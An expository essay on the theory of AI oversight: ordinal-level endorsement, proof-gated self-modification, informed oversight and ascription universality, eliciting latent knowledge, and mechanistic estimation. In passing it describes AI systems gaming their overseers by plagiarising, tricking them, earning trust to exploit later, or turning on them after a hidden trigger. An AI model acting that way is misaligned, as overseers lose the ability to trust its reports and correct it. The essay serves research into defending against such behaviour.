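Computer programs can represent ordinals. A program that prints nothing represents 0. A program that prints only programs representing ordinals represents the smallest ordinal greater than all of theirs. So a program that prints the program for 0 represents 1, and one that prints the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on without end represents ω, the first infinite ordinal. An agent's level is the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal represented by a program that the agent knows represents an ordinal.

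Agent A "totally endorses" agent B if A knows that everything B knows is true and also knows B's code. Knowing the code means that for each property, A knows a program that lists exactly the numbers B knows to have it. Alexander's theorem is:

**If A totally endorses B, then A has a higher level than B.**

The proof is short:

1. A knows a program p that prints exactly the programs B knows to stand for ordinals.
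2. A knows that B is truthful, so A knows that all these programs really do stand for ordinals.
3. A therefore knows that p stands for an ordinal, and this ordinal is larger than all the ones B recognises.

William Reinhardt had already shown that no agent can totally endorse itself. An endless chain of agents that each totally endorse the next is also impossible, for the same reason that Pakhomov and Walsh's ranks rule out an endless chain of reliable theories. Alexander's argument doesn't depend on arithmetic or self-referential sentences.

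Alexander takes this as evidence against an intelligence explosion, in which machines keep designing more intelligent machines. A designer presumably knows the code of the machine it designs and makes sure the machine believes no mathematical falsehoods. The designer would then totally endorse the machine, and so rank above it.

The theorem's weak point is its assumption about truthfulness. People who train a neural network have its complete code but no proof that its conclusions are true, so the theorem doesn't stop them from building a system that outranks them. Alexander describes another loophole, in which two designers each write half of a machine's code and keep it secret from the other. Neither knows the whole code, so the machine might outrank both. The follow-up paper, *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (2020), argues that idealised AI reproduction requires such collaboration. Its title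 refers to the biological principle that no line of organisms can reproduce forever without sex.

The requirement that A know B to be truthful about ordinals matters for oversight because an overseer can trust some of a system's claims without knowing this. For example, the overseer that reasons in PA accepts ZF's Π1 theorems by assuming Con(ZF), although ZF recognises far larger ordinals than the overseer does. An overseer can therefore rank below a system and still have a justified general trust in some of its claims. It has to outrank the system only if it wants to know that the system is right about everything.

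### Changes that carry their own proofs

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) proposes that a system should be free to modify itself as long as every change comes with a proof. An untrusted proposer, such as a language model, writes both the change and the proof. A small trusted program, the gate, checks the proof and rejects the change if the proof fails. Programming languages that let programs rewrite their own rules have existed since the 1980s, but it was almost impossible to prove anything about them. Amin argues that this has changed because proof checkers have become practical and language models can write the proofs.

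Amin's example is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, whose own rules can be changed. The gate requires a proof in Lean that any program that already worked will still give the same result. One proposed change lets a number be used as a function, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 24, the product of the three numbers, while (+ 1 2) still evaluates to 3. The gate accepts this change. It rejects another that would double every numerical result, because no valid proof exists.

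Löb's theorem poses no difficulty here because the gate checks a particular proof of a particular change. Researchers on the Löbian obstacle started from the same idea but ran into trouble when a change altered the standard for accepting later changes. To justify replacing a gate with one that trusts the same logic, a system would have to establish in advance that proofs nobody has written yet are sound. Amin arranges the gates in levels, and a system can change a gate's policy only with the approval of the gate above it. Amin leaves open the theory of repeated reflection and the question of which systems and gates can't be combined.

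A simpler option is to leave part of the system permanently fixed. A reader commenting on *seeking collaborators*, Demski's description of the tiling research, suggests a "fixed meta level", where the learning algorithm stays the same while the system it trains becomes very powerful. The reader expects this to make desirable properties easier to prove, though full self-improvement would still need a solution to the Löbian obstacle.

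If an automatic gate always reaches a decision and never accepts a change that isn't an improvement, it must reject some improvements. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a simple example. Suppose a program counts as good if it outputs 1, and the current program outputs 0. A proposed replacement runs the gate on its own code, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. Accepting the replacement would make it no better than the current program, so the gate must reject it, and the replacement is then an improvement. Adding randomness doesn't help, even if the gate may be wrong up to a third of the time.

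Amin's gate is consistent with this theorem because it rejects every change that lacks a proof, even a good one. Moser and colleagues describe another way to get a guarantee. If the gate runs each candidate for a limited time and checks only a limited number of candidates, it can reliably find one that scores better within those limits. But they also construct a series of updates that each raise this limited score and lower the true one, so a gate could follow its rule correctly, approve every update, and make the system worse at each step.

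Amin's interpreter can't drift in this way on the property its gate protects. If each change preserves the results of all working programs, so does any number of changes. An overseer could therefore approve the whole process in advance without predicting the changes. But the overseer would know only that the old programs still work, and would have to judge the new abilities by other means.

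## Knowing what the overseen system knows

An overseer that judges a system's new abilities by their results can miss what the system knows about those results. Suppose the overseer asks for an original short story, and the system copies one from an obscure book. The overseer hasn't read the book and can't search every book in print, so it rewards the story highly, and the system learns to copy.

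To judge an action reliably, the overseer needs to know whatever the system knows about how good that action is. Paul Christiano calls this the problem of informed oversight. This requirement is the best argument that oversight needs something like containment, although the overseer has to contain the system's knowledge rather than its proofs.

Arbital's *Informed oversight* points out that being smarter than the system isn't enough. Let U(y) be the true value of an action y, and B(y) the overseer's reward for it. The rewards encourage good actions if the system, using everything it knows, can't improve on B(y) as an estimate of U(y). The plagiarist can improve on it, because it knows that B(y) is too high. One remedy is to show the overseer the system's thoughts along with its action. This requires the overseer to understand something about how the system thinks, and the LessWrong page *informed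 oversight* expresses hope for a solution that assumes less.

### Ascribing beliefs to a computation

Christiano (2019), in *Towards formalizing universality*, tried to define an overseer that knows everything a given computation C knows. To find out what the overseer believes, one asks it in English and accepts the answer. This won't work for C, which may be dishonest or have no language at all. There are other ways to ascribe beliefs to it:

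- Give C questions in some encoding, and ask which beliefs would explain its answers.
- Treat C as pursuing a goal, and ask which beliefs would make its behaviour sensible. A chess program that gives up a pawn to gain three moves may "believe" that a pawn is worth about that much.
- Ask how C's behaviour depends on the facts. If C outputs 1 for 113,327 and would have output 0 had that number not been prime, then C "knows" that it is prime.

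The third method requires a definition of what C would have done if a mathematical fact had been different, and Christiano isn't sure that anyone can make this precise. He requires the overseer to do at least as well as the beliefs that any reasonable method ascribes to C, instead of looking for the one set of beliefs that C really has.

### Dominance

No overseer could estimate every quantity more accurately than C, so the simplest definition of "better informed" is too strict. C will sometimes make a lucky guess, and even someone who learns a true fact will change some of their other estimates for the worse.

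Christiano therefore defines the comparison from the viewpoint of an observer, such as an engineer who has to decide whether to rely on the overseer. Write 𝔼[X] for the observer's expected value of a quantity X, 𝔼¹[X] for the overseer's, and 𝔼²[X] for the one ascribed to C. The overseer epistemically dominates C if, for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ of the two sets of beliefs,

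**𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)].**

The vertical bar means "given that". In words, whatever the observer learns about the beliefs of the overseer and C, its best estimate of X is the estimate it expects the overseer to have.

For example, let X be 1 if a computer design contains a backdoor and 0 otherwise. The observer learns that the overseer puts the chance of a backdoor at about 10%, while C puts it at about 90%. If the overseer dominates C, the observer also answers about 10%, because it assumes that the overseer has already accounted for any good reason behind C's higher figure.

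The word "nice" excludes information that is too exact. If X depends on the overseer's estimate of X, the observer may be able to defer to that estimate only when it learns the estimate to limited precision, as a logical inductor does with its future self.

The definition's formula implies that an observer that is certain of a fact must expect the overseer to be certain of it too. One reader objected that the overseer would then have to know a random number that the observer had just thought of. The reader proposed a weaker condition, under which learning more about the two sets of beliefs shouldn't change the observer's estimate of X once the observer knows the overseer's estimate.

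Christiano replied that this has the same problem. Suppose there are two quantities that only the overseer and C can estimate, and X is the second. The observer knows which one X is, but the overseer doesn't, so the overseer's estimate of X mixes its estimates of both quantities. If the observer then learns the overseer's estimate of the second quantity, it will change its mind about X.

So a debate with Alice as judge can dominate C from Bob's viewpoint only if Bob believes that Alice knows everything he knows. One could judge the overseer from a less informed viewpoint, but an observer who knows little chemistry, for example, might miss a chemical disaster that a chemist would foresee. Christiano regards this dependence on a viewpoint as a flaw. He thinks a better definition would remove it, perhaps by specifying directly what makes a belief justified, but he sees no obvious way to do that.

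### From universality to safe oversight

No single overseer can dominate every computation, because some other computation will always know more. Christiano therefore considers a family of overseers, with one overseer A[C] for each computation C:

**The family is ascription universal, from the observer's viewpoint, if for every C the beliefs that A[C] states dominate all the beliefs that any reasonable method ascribes to C.**

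In the idealised version, A[C] depends only on the size of C. For example, A[C] might be a debate between perfect players that lasts slightly longer for a more complex C. In the practical version, A[C] can also examine C. If C trains a neural network, for instance, the debaters might train alongside the network and see its internal activity throughout. In both versions, A[C] should need only slightly more computing power than C.

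Now suppose the overseer rewards each action according to how good it expects the action to be, and the system always takes the action with the higher reward. It takes action a instead of action b. Let X be U(a) − U(b), the true difference in value, and let Φ be the fact that the overseer expects a to be better. Then

𝔼[X | Φ] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ] > 0,

so the observer also expects a to be better.

Universality matters when Φ includes information about the system's beliefs. Suppose the system proposes a computer design because it knows of a backdoor that an attacker could use. An observer who learned this would normally stop trusting the overseer's approval. But if the overseer dominates the system, the observer expects the overseer to know about the backdoor too, and to have lowered the reward. The same applies if the system tries to exploit a predictable flaw in the overseer's reasoning, so the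 observer doesn't expect the system to succeed in tricking the overseer.

Not expecting something is weaker than knowing it won't happen. Christiano concedes that C will sometimes succeed by luck, using an assumption that the overseer considers silly but turns out to be right. Such a success becomes likely if someone tries many computations and keeps the one that tricks the overseer. He therefore treats the whole search as the computation that the overseer must dominate.

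The overseer also learns only what the system knows now. A system might behave well until it sees the factors of a particular 617-digit number, and then betray its overseer. During training it may have no belief about what it would do in that case, so the overseer would have no such belief to learn. *Nuances with ascription universality* (Hubinger, 2019) discusses a related case in which training turns a search for chances to betray the overseer into something like a table of stored responses. There may be no reasonable way to ascribe beliefs to a table, which would make it easy to dominate. The overseer would instead have to dominate the training process that produced the table.

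### How dominance differs from interpretation

| | Interpretation | Dominance |
|---|---|---|
| What it compares | Theorems and proofs | Expected values, including probabilities |
| What it depends on | The two theories alone | Also the beliefs of an observer |
| Link with truth | None in general: PA interprets PA + ¬Con(PA) | The observer must expect the overseer's beliefs to be accurate |
| Size | Ignored: a translated proof may be too long to write down | A[C] should be only slightly more powerful than C |
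| Following the steps | The overseer can rebuild every proof | The overseer needs the conclusions and a reason to believe them |

An overseer can simulate a system's reasoning without dominating the system, or the reverse. For example, an overseer that reasons in ZF can rebuild every argument of a system that assumes the continuum hypothesis. But if the observer has good reason to think the hypothesis is true, the overseer dominates the system only if it also believes the hypothesis.

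Conversely, suppose a system chooses an axiom by tossing a coin, and the axiom happens to be a true Π1 sentence that PA can't prove. An overseer in PA can't interpret this system. But an observer who knows about the coin, but not whether the sentence is true, learns nothing from the system's confidence in it, so the overseer may still dominate the system. Universality doesn't require the overseer to match beliefs that the system has no good reason to hold.

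### Deduction, models and stranger methods

Christiano tests the definition on computations that search for a program that fits past data and then use it to answer new questions. In the easiest case, the program makes short deductions from axioms such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". An overseer that can see the data proceeds as follows:

1. It repeats the program's deductions and finds that the axioms make the past data likely.
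2. By Bayes' theorem, the axioms are then probably true.
3. It uses the axioms to derive everything else that the program concludes.

To illustrate the second step, suppose the axioms correctly predict 20 yes-or-no outcomes, which pure guessing would manage about once in a million attempts. Even if the overseer gave the axioms a 1 in 10,000 chance at first, it should now be about 99% confident in them, at least if guessing is the only alternative. Steps 1 and 3 resemble an interpretation with a trivial translation, but no interpretation requires step 2, in which the overseer comes to believe the axioms because their predictions were correct.

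Translation is harder if the program makes its predictions by simulating physics. If it simulates every atom in a room containing Alice and Bob, one could reasonably say that it has many beliefs about them, although its calculations refer only to atoms. To match those beliefs, the overseer has to find a "bridging hypothesis" that relates atoms to people, and it can test each candidate by how much it explains. Christiano hopes that finding this hypothesis won't be much harder than finding the physics was, since the physics must already encode part of the connection to predict facts about people.

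In his strangest example, an optimisation rule fills in a large table of numbers, and one corner of the table gives the forecast. Each row stands for some property of the world, but the rows aren't labelled. The number in row i and column j is supposed to be the probability that properties i and j both hold, so the numbers constrain one another. If i and j together imply k, for example, the number for i and j can't exceed the number for i and k. The overseer must guess what the rows mean and then decide whether to believe the rest of the table.

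The program may succeed because the rule happens to produce good forecasts, or because the world tends to fit tables of this kind, which would explain both the forecasts and the constraints. Christiano hopes that a careful Bayesian would prefer the second explanation exactly when people would accept it on reflection, but he calls the discussion speculative. These opaque methods that "just work" worry him more than systems that design their own successors. An overseer that already understands why a system trusts its design for a successor has a good start on understanding the successor.

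Christiano has argued that an overseer needs only the facts the system knows, so it doesn't have to reverse-engineer the whole system. Linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, is a simple example. Running it is much easier than choosing a good line by hand, but the resulting line probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks.

The overseer can also rely on an intuition because of its track record. If a mathematician's hunches about theorems keep being proved right by others, the overseer can conclude that the hunches are generally reliable without knowing where they come from. But a source might tell the truth only to earn trust that it plans to exploit later. Its track record would look the same as an honest source's, so the overseer would have to learn about the plan from what happens inside the source.

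### Translations that do the work themselves

"Reasonable" is the least precise word in the definition. Suppose a program just counts up from 1. One could read each number it prints as a claim about that number's smallest prime factor, so that "15" means "the smallest prime factor of 15 is 3". Under this reading the program has correct beliefs about numbers that nobody knows how to factor, but whoever interprets its output has to do all the factoring. Christiano excludes such cases by requiring that ascribing the beliefs not involve doing the hard computation. He has no formal definition of this condition and relies on examples.

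One reader argued that nobody can deduce an agent's beliefs from its outputs without first making assumptions about how rational it is. Others asked whether a program that adds numbers has beliefs about addition. Christiano answered that one may ascribe any fixed beliefs to such a program, even beliefs about what pleases God, because they don't make it harder to dominate. A program becomes harder to dominate only through work that makes its beliefs accurate.

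The definition of interpretation restricts translations much more tightly, but even it allows Feferman's translation, which turns a false claim into a theorem.

In 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit Christiano founded, posed a problem called eliciting latent knowledge, in which the same difficulty arises during training. Suppose an AI model predicts what a security camera will show in a vault that contains a diamond. A thief could take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. The model's internal state might represent the theft even though the video it predicts looks normal. To find out, the overseer trains a second program, the reporter, to read that internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

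People can provide correct answers only for cases they can judge themselves. At least two reporters would fit these answers perfectly. A direct translator reports what the model knows, while a simulator of the human judge reports what a person would conclude from the video. When there is a photograph in front of the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is there. Both turn internal states into English and both fit the training data, so the choice between them has to depend on something else about the translation.

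### Matching a network to any algorithm

Network interpretability has a version of this problem too. Researchers often want to show that a network carries out a particular algorithm. One approach, causal abstraction, tests this by changing the network's internal state.

One test task is completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". A simple algorithm for this task stores in one intermediate variable whether the first or the second name is repeated, then answers with the other name. To test whether a network uses this algorithm, a researcher runs it on one sentence, replaces the part of its internal state that supposedly holds the variable with the value from a second sentence, and checks whether the network's answer matches the algorithm's answer after the same replacement. The share of matches is called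 the interchange intervention accuracy.

The variable may be spread over many neurons, so the researcher first uses a reversible "alignment map" to rewrite the internal state in new coordinates. Most studies allow only linear maps, such as rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without this restriction. They proved that some alignment map makes any algorithm for a task fit any network, given five assumptions:

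1. There are at most as many possible inputs as whole numbers, as with text or digital images.
2. Different inputs give different internal states in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some internal state that leads to it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

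The inserted values must also be ones that actual inputs can produce, perhaps with earlier interventions. This is the usual practice.

The second and third assumptions show how a map could make a network appear to follow an algorithm by doing the hard part of the computation itself. Since the internal state determines the input, the map can recover the input and calculate the algorithm's variable from it. After the intervention, the map can produce an internal state that leads the rest of the network to the required answer.

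Sutter and colleagues proved that the second assumption almost certainly holds for transformers, the usual kind of language model, when they are randomly initialised and one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory when a model has a very large vocabulary, though it seems to hold in practice.

They then trained such maps, using Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters for the name task. Only the two largest sizes learn this task. Non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on untrained, randomly initialised models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but the most complex map gave near-perfect accuracy throughout training.

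In a second task, a small network decided whether two pairs of items were alike, meaning that the items matched in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, accuracy for two natural algorithms fell sharply in the third layer. Earlier research had taken this fall as a sign of where the network did its calculation. With non-linear maps the fall disappeared, and accuracy was over 80% even for an untrained network. A third algorithm, which copies the first item, stayed near 50% with every type of map. Further experiments suggested that the non-linear map was too small for this algorithm.

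The maps might simply memorise their training data. Sutter and colleagues agree that their theorem describes an extreme form of overfitting and doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn the map from limited data. But in the main experiments the maps also worked on new examples, though they failed when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training. Requiring a map to work on data quite unlike its training data therefore makes sense, but nobody has established how different the data should be.

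Another reply is to keep allowing only linear maps, because their accuracy followed the largest model's performance on the name task more closely. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitively appealing but can't justify it formally. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network itself, which suggests they had learned part of the task. Evidence also suggests that networks store some information in non-linear ways, which a linear map could miss. Earlier researchers who trained small programs to read information out of networks proposed complexity penalties and several other remedies but never agreed on one.

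Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, approach the problem by comparing networks with each other. They use the similarity of two networks' internal representations to give conditions for the networks to share an algorithmic explanation.

The theorem shows that the existence of a map is no evidence about what a network knows unless something limits the map. Successful tests with simple maps may still be informative. But an overseer that searched for a translation of a system's thoughts and accepted whichever one scored best could end up with a translation that reflects the search rather than the system's thoughts.

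### Estimating behaviour without a readable translation

ARC's current research aims to build a mechanistic estimator, an algorithm that takes a network's weights and estimates some property of the network's behaviour, such as how often it would cause a catastrophe. This approach avoids the need for a translation that people can read.

The usual way to estimate the probability of a catastrophe is to run the network on many random inputs and count how often one occurs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains how using knowledge of the network's structure can do better. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of all three is one in 10^18. Sampling would need about 10^18 runs to estimate that chance, while estimating each condition separately takes about three million.

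ARC expects that an explanation of a real network's structure could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, but only the estimator has to be able to use it. According to ARC's "matching sampling principle", every type of network has an estimator that, given a suitable explanation of the weights, is at least as accurate as sampling in about the same computing time.

The first version of the principle allowed an explanation that just contained the answer. ARC closed this loophole by requiring the estimator to answer randomly chosen questions about the network, using the same explanation for all of them. A short explanation can't list every answer, so it has to contain something more general.

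"Mechanistic" still has no formal definition. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives a rule of thumb, which is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Suppose a network turns n bits into a number, and the only available argument suggests that its average output is 0. An estimator checks 100 inputs and gets 1 each time. Sampling would put the average at 1, but a mechanistic estimator would estimate 100/2ⁿ unless it had an explanation for why the other outputs should also be 1. This caution is useful if the system might behave well only on the inputs that someone checks.

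In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) achieved the goal for a simple case: estimating the average output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with random weights on random inputs. An MLP is a basic network in which each layer multiplies its inputs by weights and applies a simple function to the results. Without running the network, their method calculates approximate averages, correlations and more complex statistics, called cumulants, for the first layer, then uses them to estimate those of the second layer, and so on to the output.

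For a network with n neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a typical error of ε. The new method takes time proportional to n/ε², as long as ε² shrinks at least as fast as 1/n². In tests with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling did. It did especially well with rare events. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, using about as much computation as N samples, the method sometimes came within 30% of the true probability of events 100 times rarer than 1 in N. N samples would almost certainly miss such events.

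The theorem guarantees a small error on average over random weights, so it doesn't bound the error for any particular network. It also doesn't cover trained networks, where complex statistics that the method ignores can become important. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of small trained models, includes one with only 432 parameters, and ARC would consider matching sampling on that model a major breakthrough.

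ARC plans to build its explanation of a network during training, updating it whenever the network learns something. This is because a finished network might be as hard to read as a scrambled program, and most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so thoroughly that no practical analysis reveals anything beyond its inputs and outputs. If the network learned that a chemical improves refrigerators but destroys the ozone layer, that fact would enter the explanation too, and the estimated risk of catastrophe would rise if the network planned to use the chemical. ARC describes an overseer with such an explanation as "epistemically competitive". This is close to the practical version of universality, in which A[C] can examine C throughout its training, except that the overseer's knowledge doesn't have to take the form of answers in English.

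Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, describes its plan in *Returning to ARC* (2026) as two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the regularity, which he thinks is less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. ARC has launched a contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, to improve its estimators for random networks.

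Even a perfect estimator would need a precise description of what to estimate. In the vault, "the camera shows a diamond" is easy to define, but the overseer wants to know whether the diamond is there. ARC once hoped to tell the two apart by detecting when a good result happens for the wrong reason. ARC now says nobody has managed to state this idea as a mathematical conjecture, and work on it has mostly stopped while researchers first try to explain why networks perform well.
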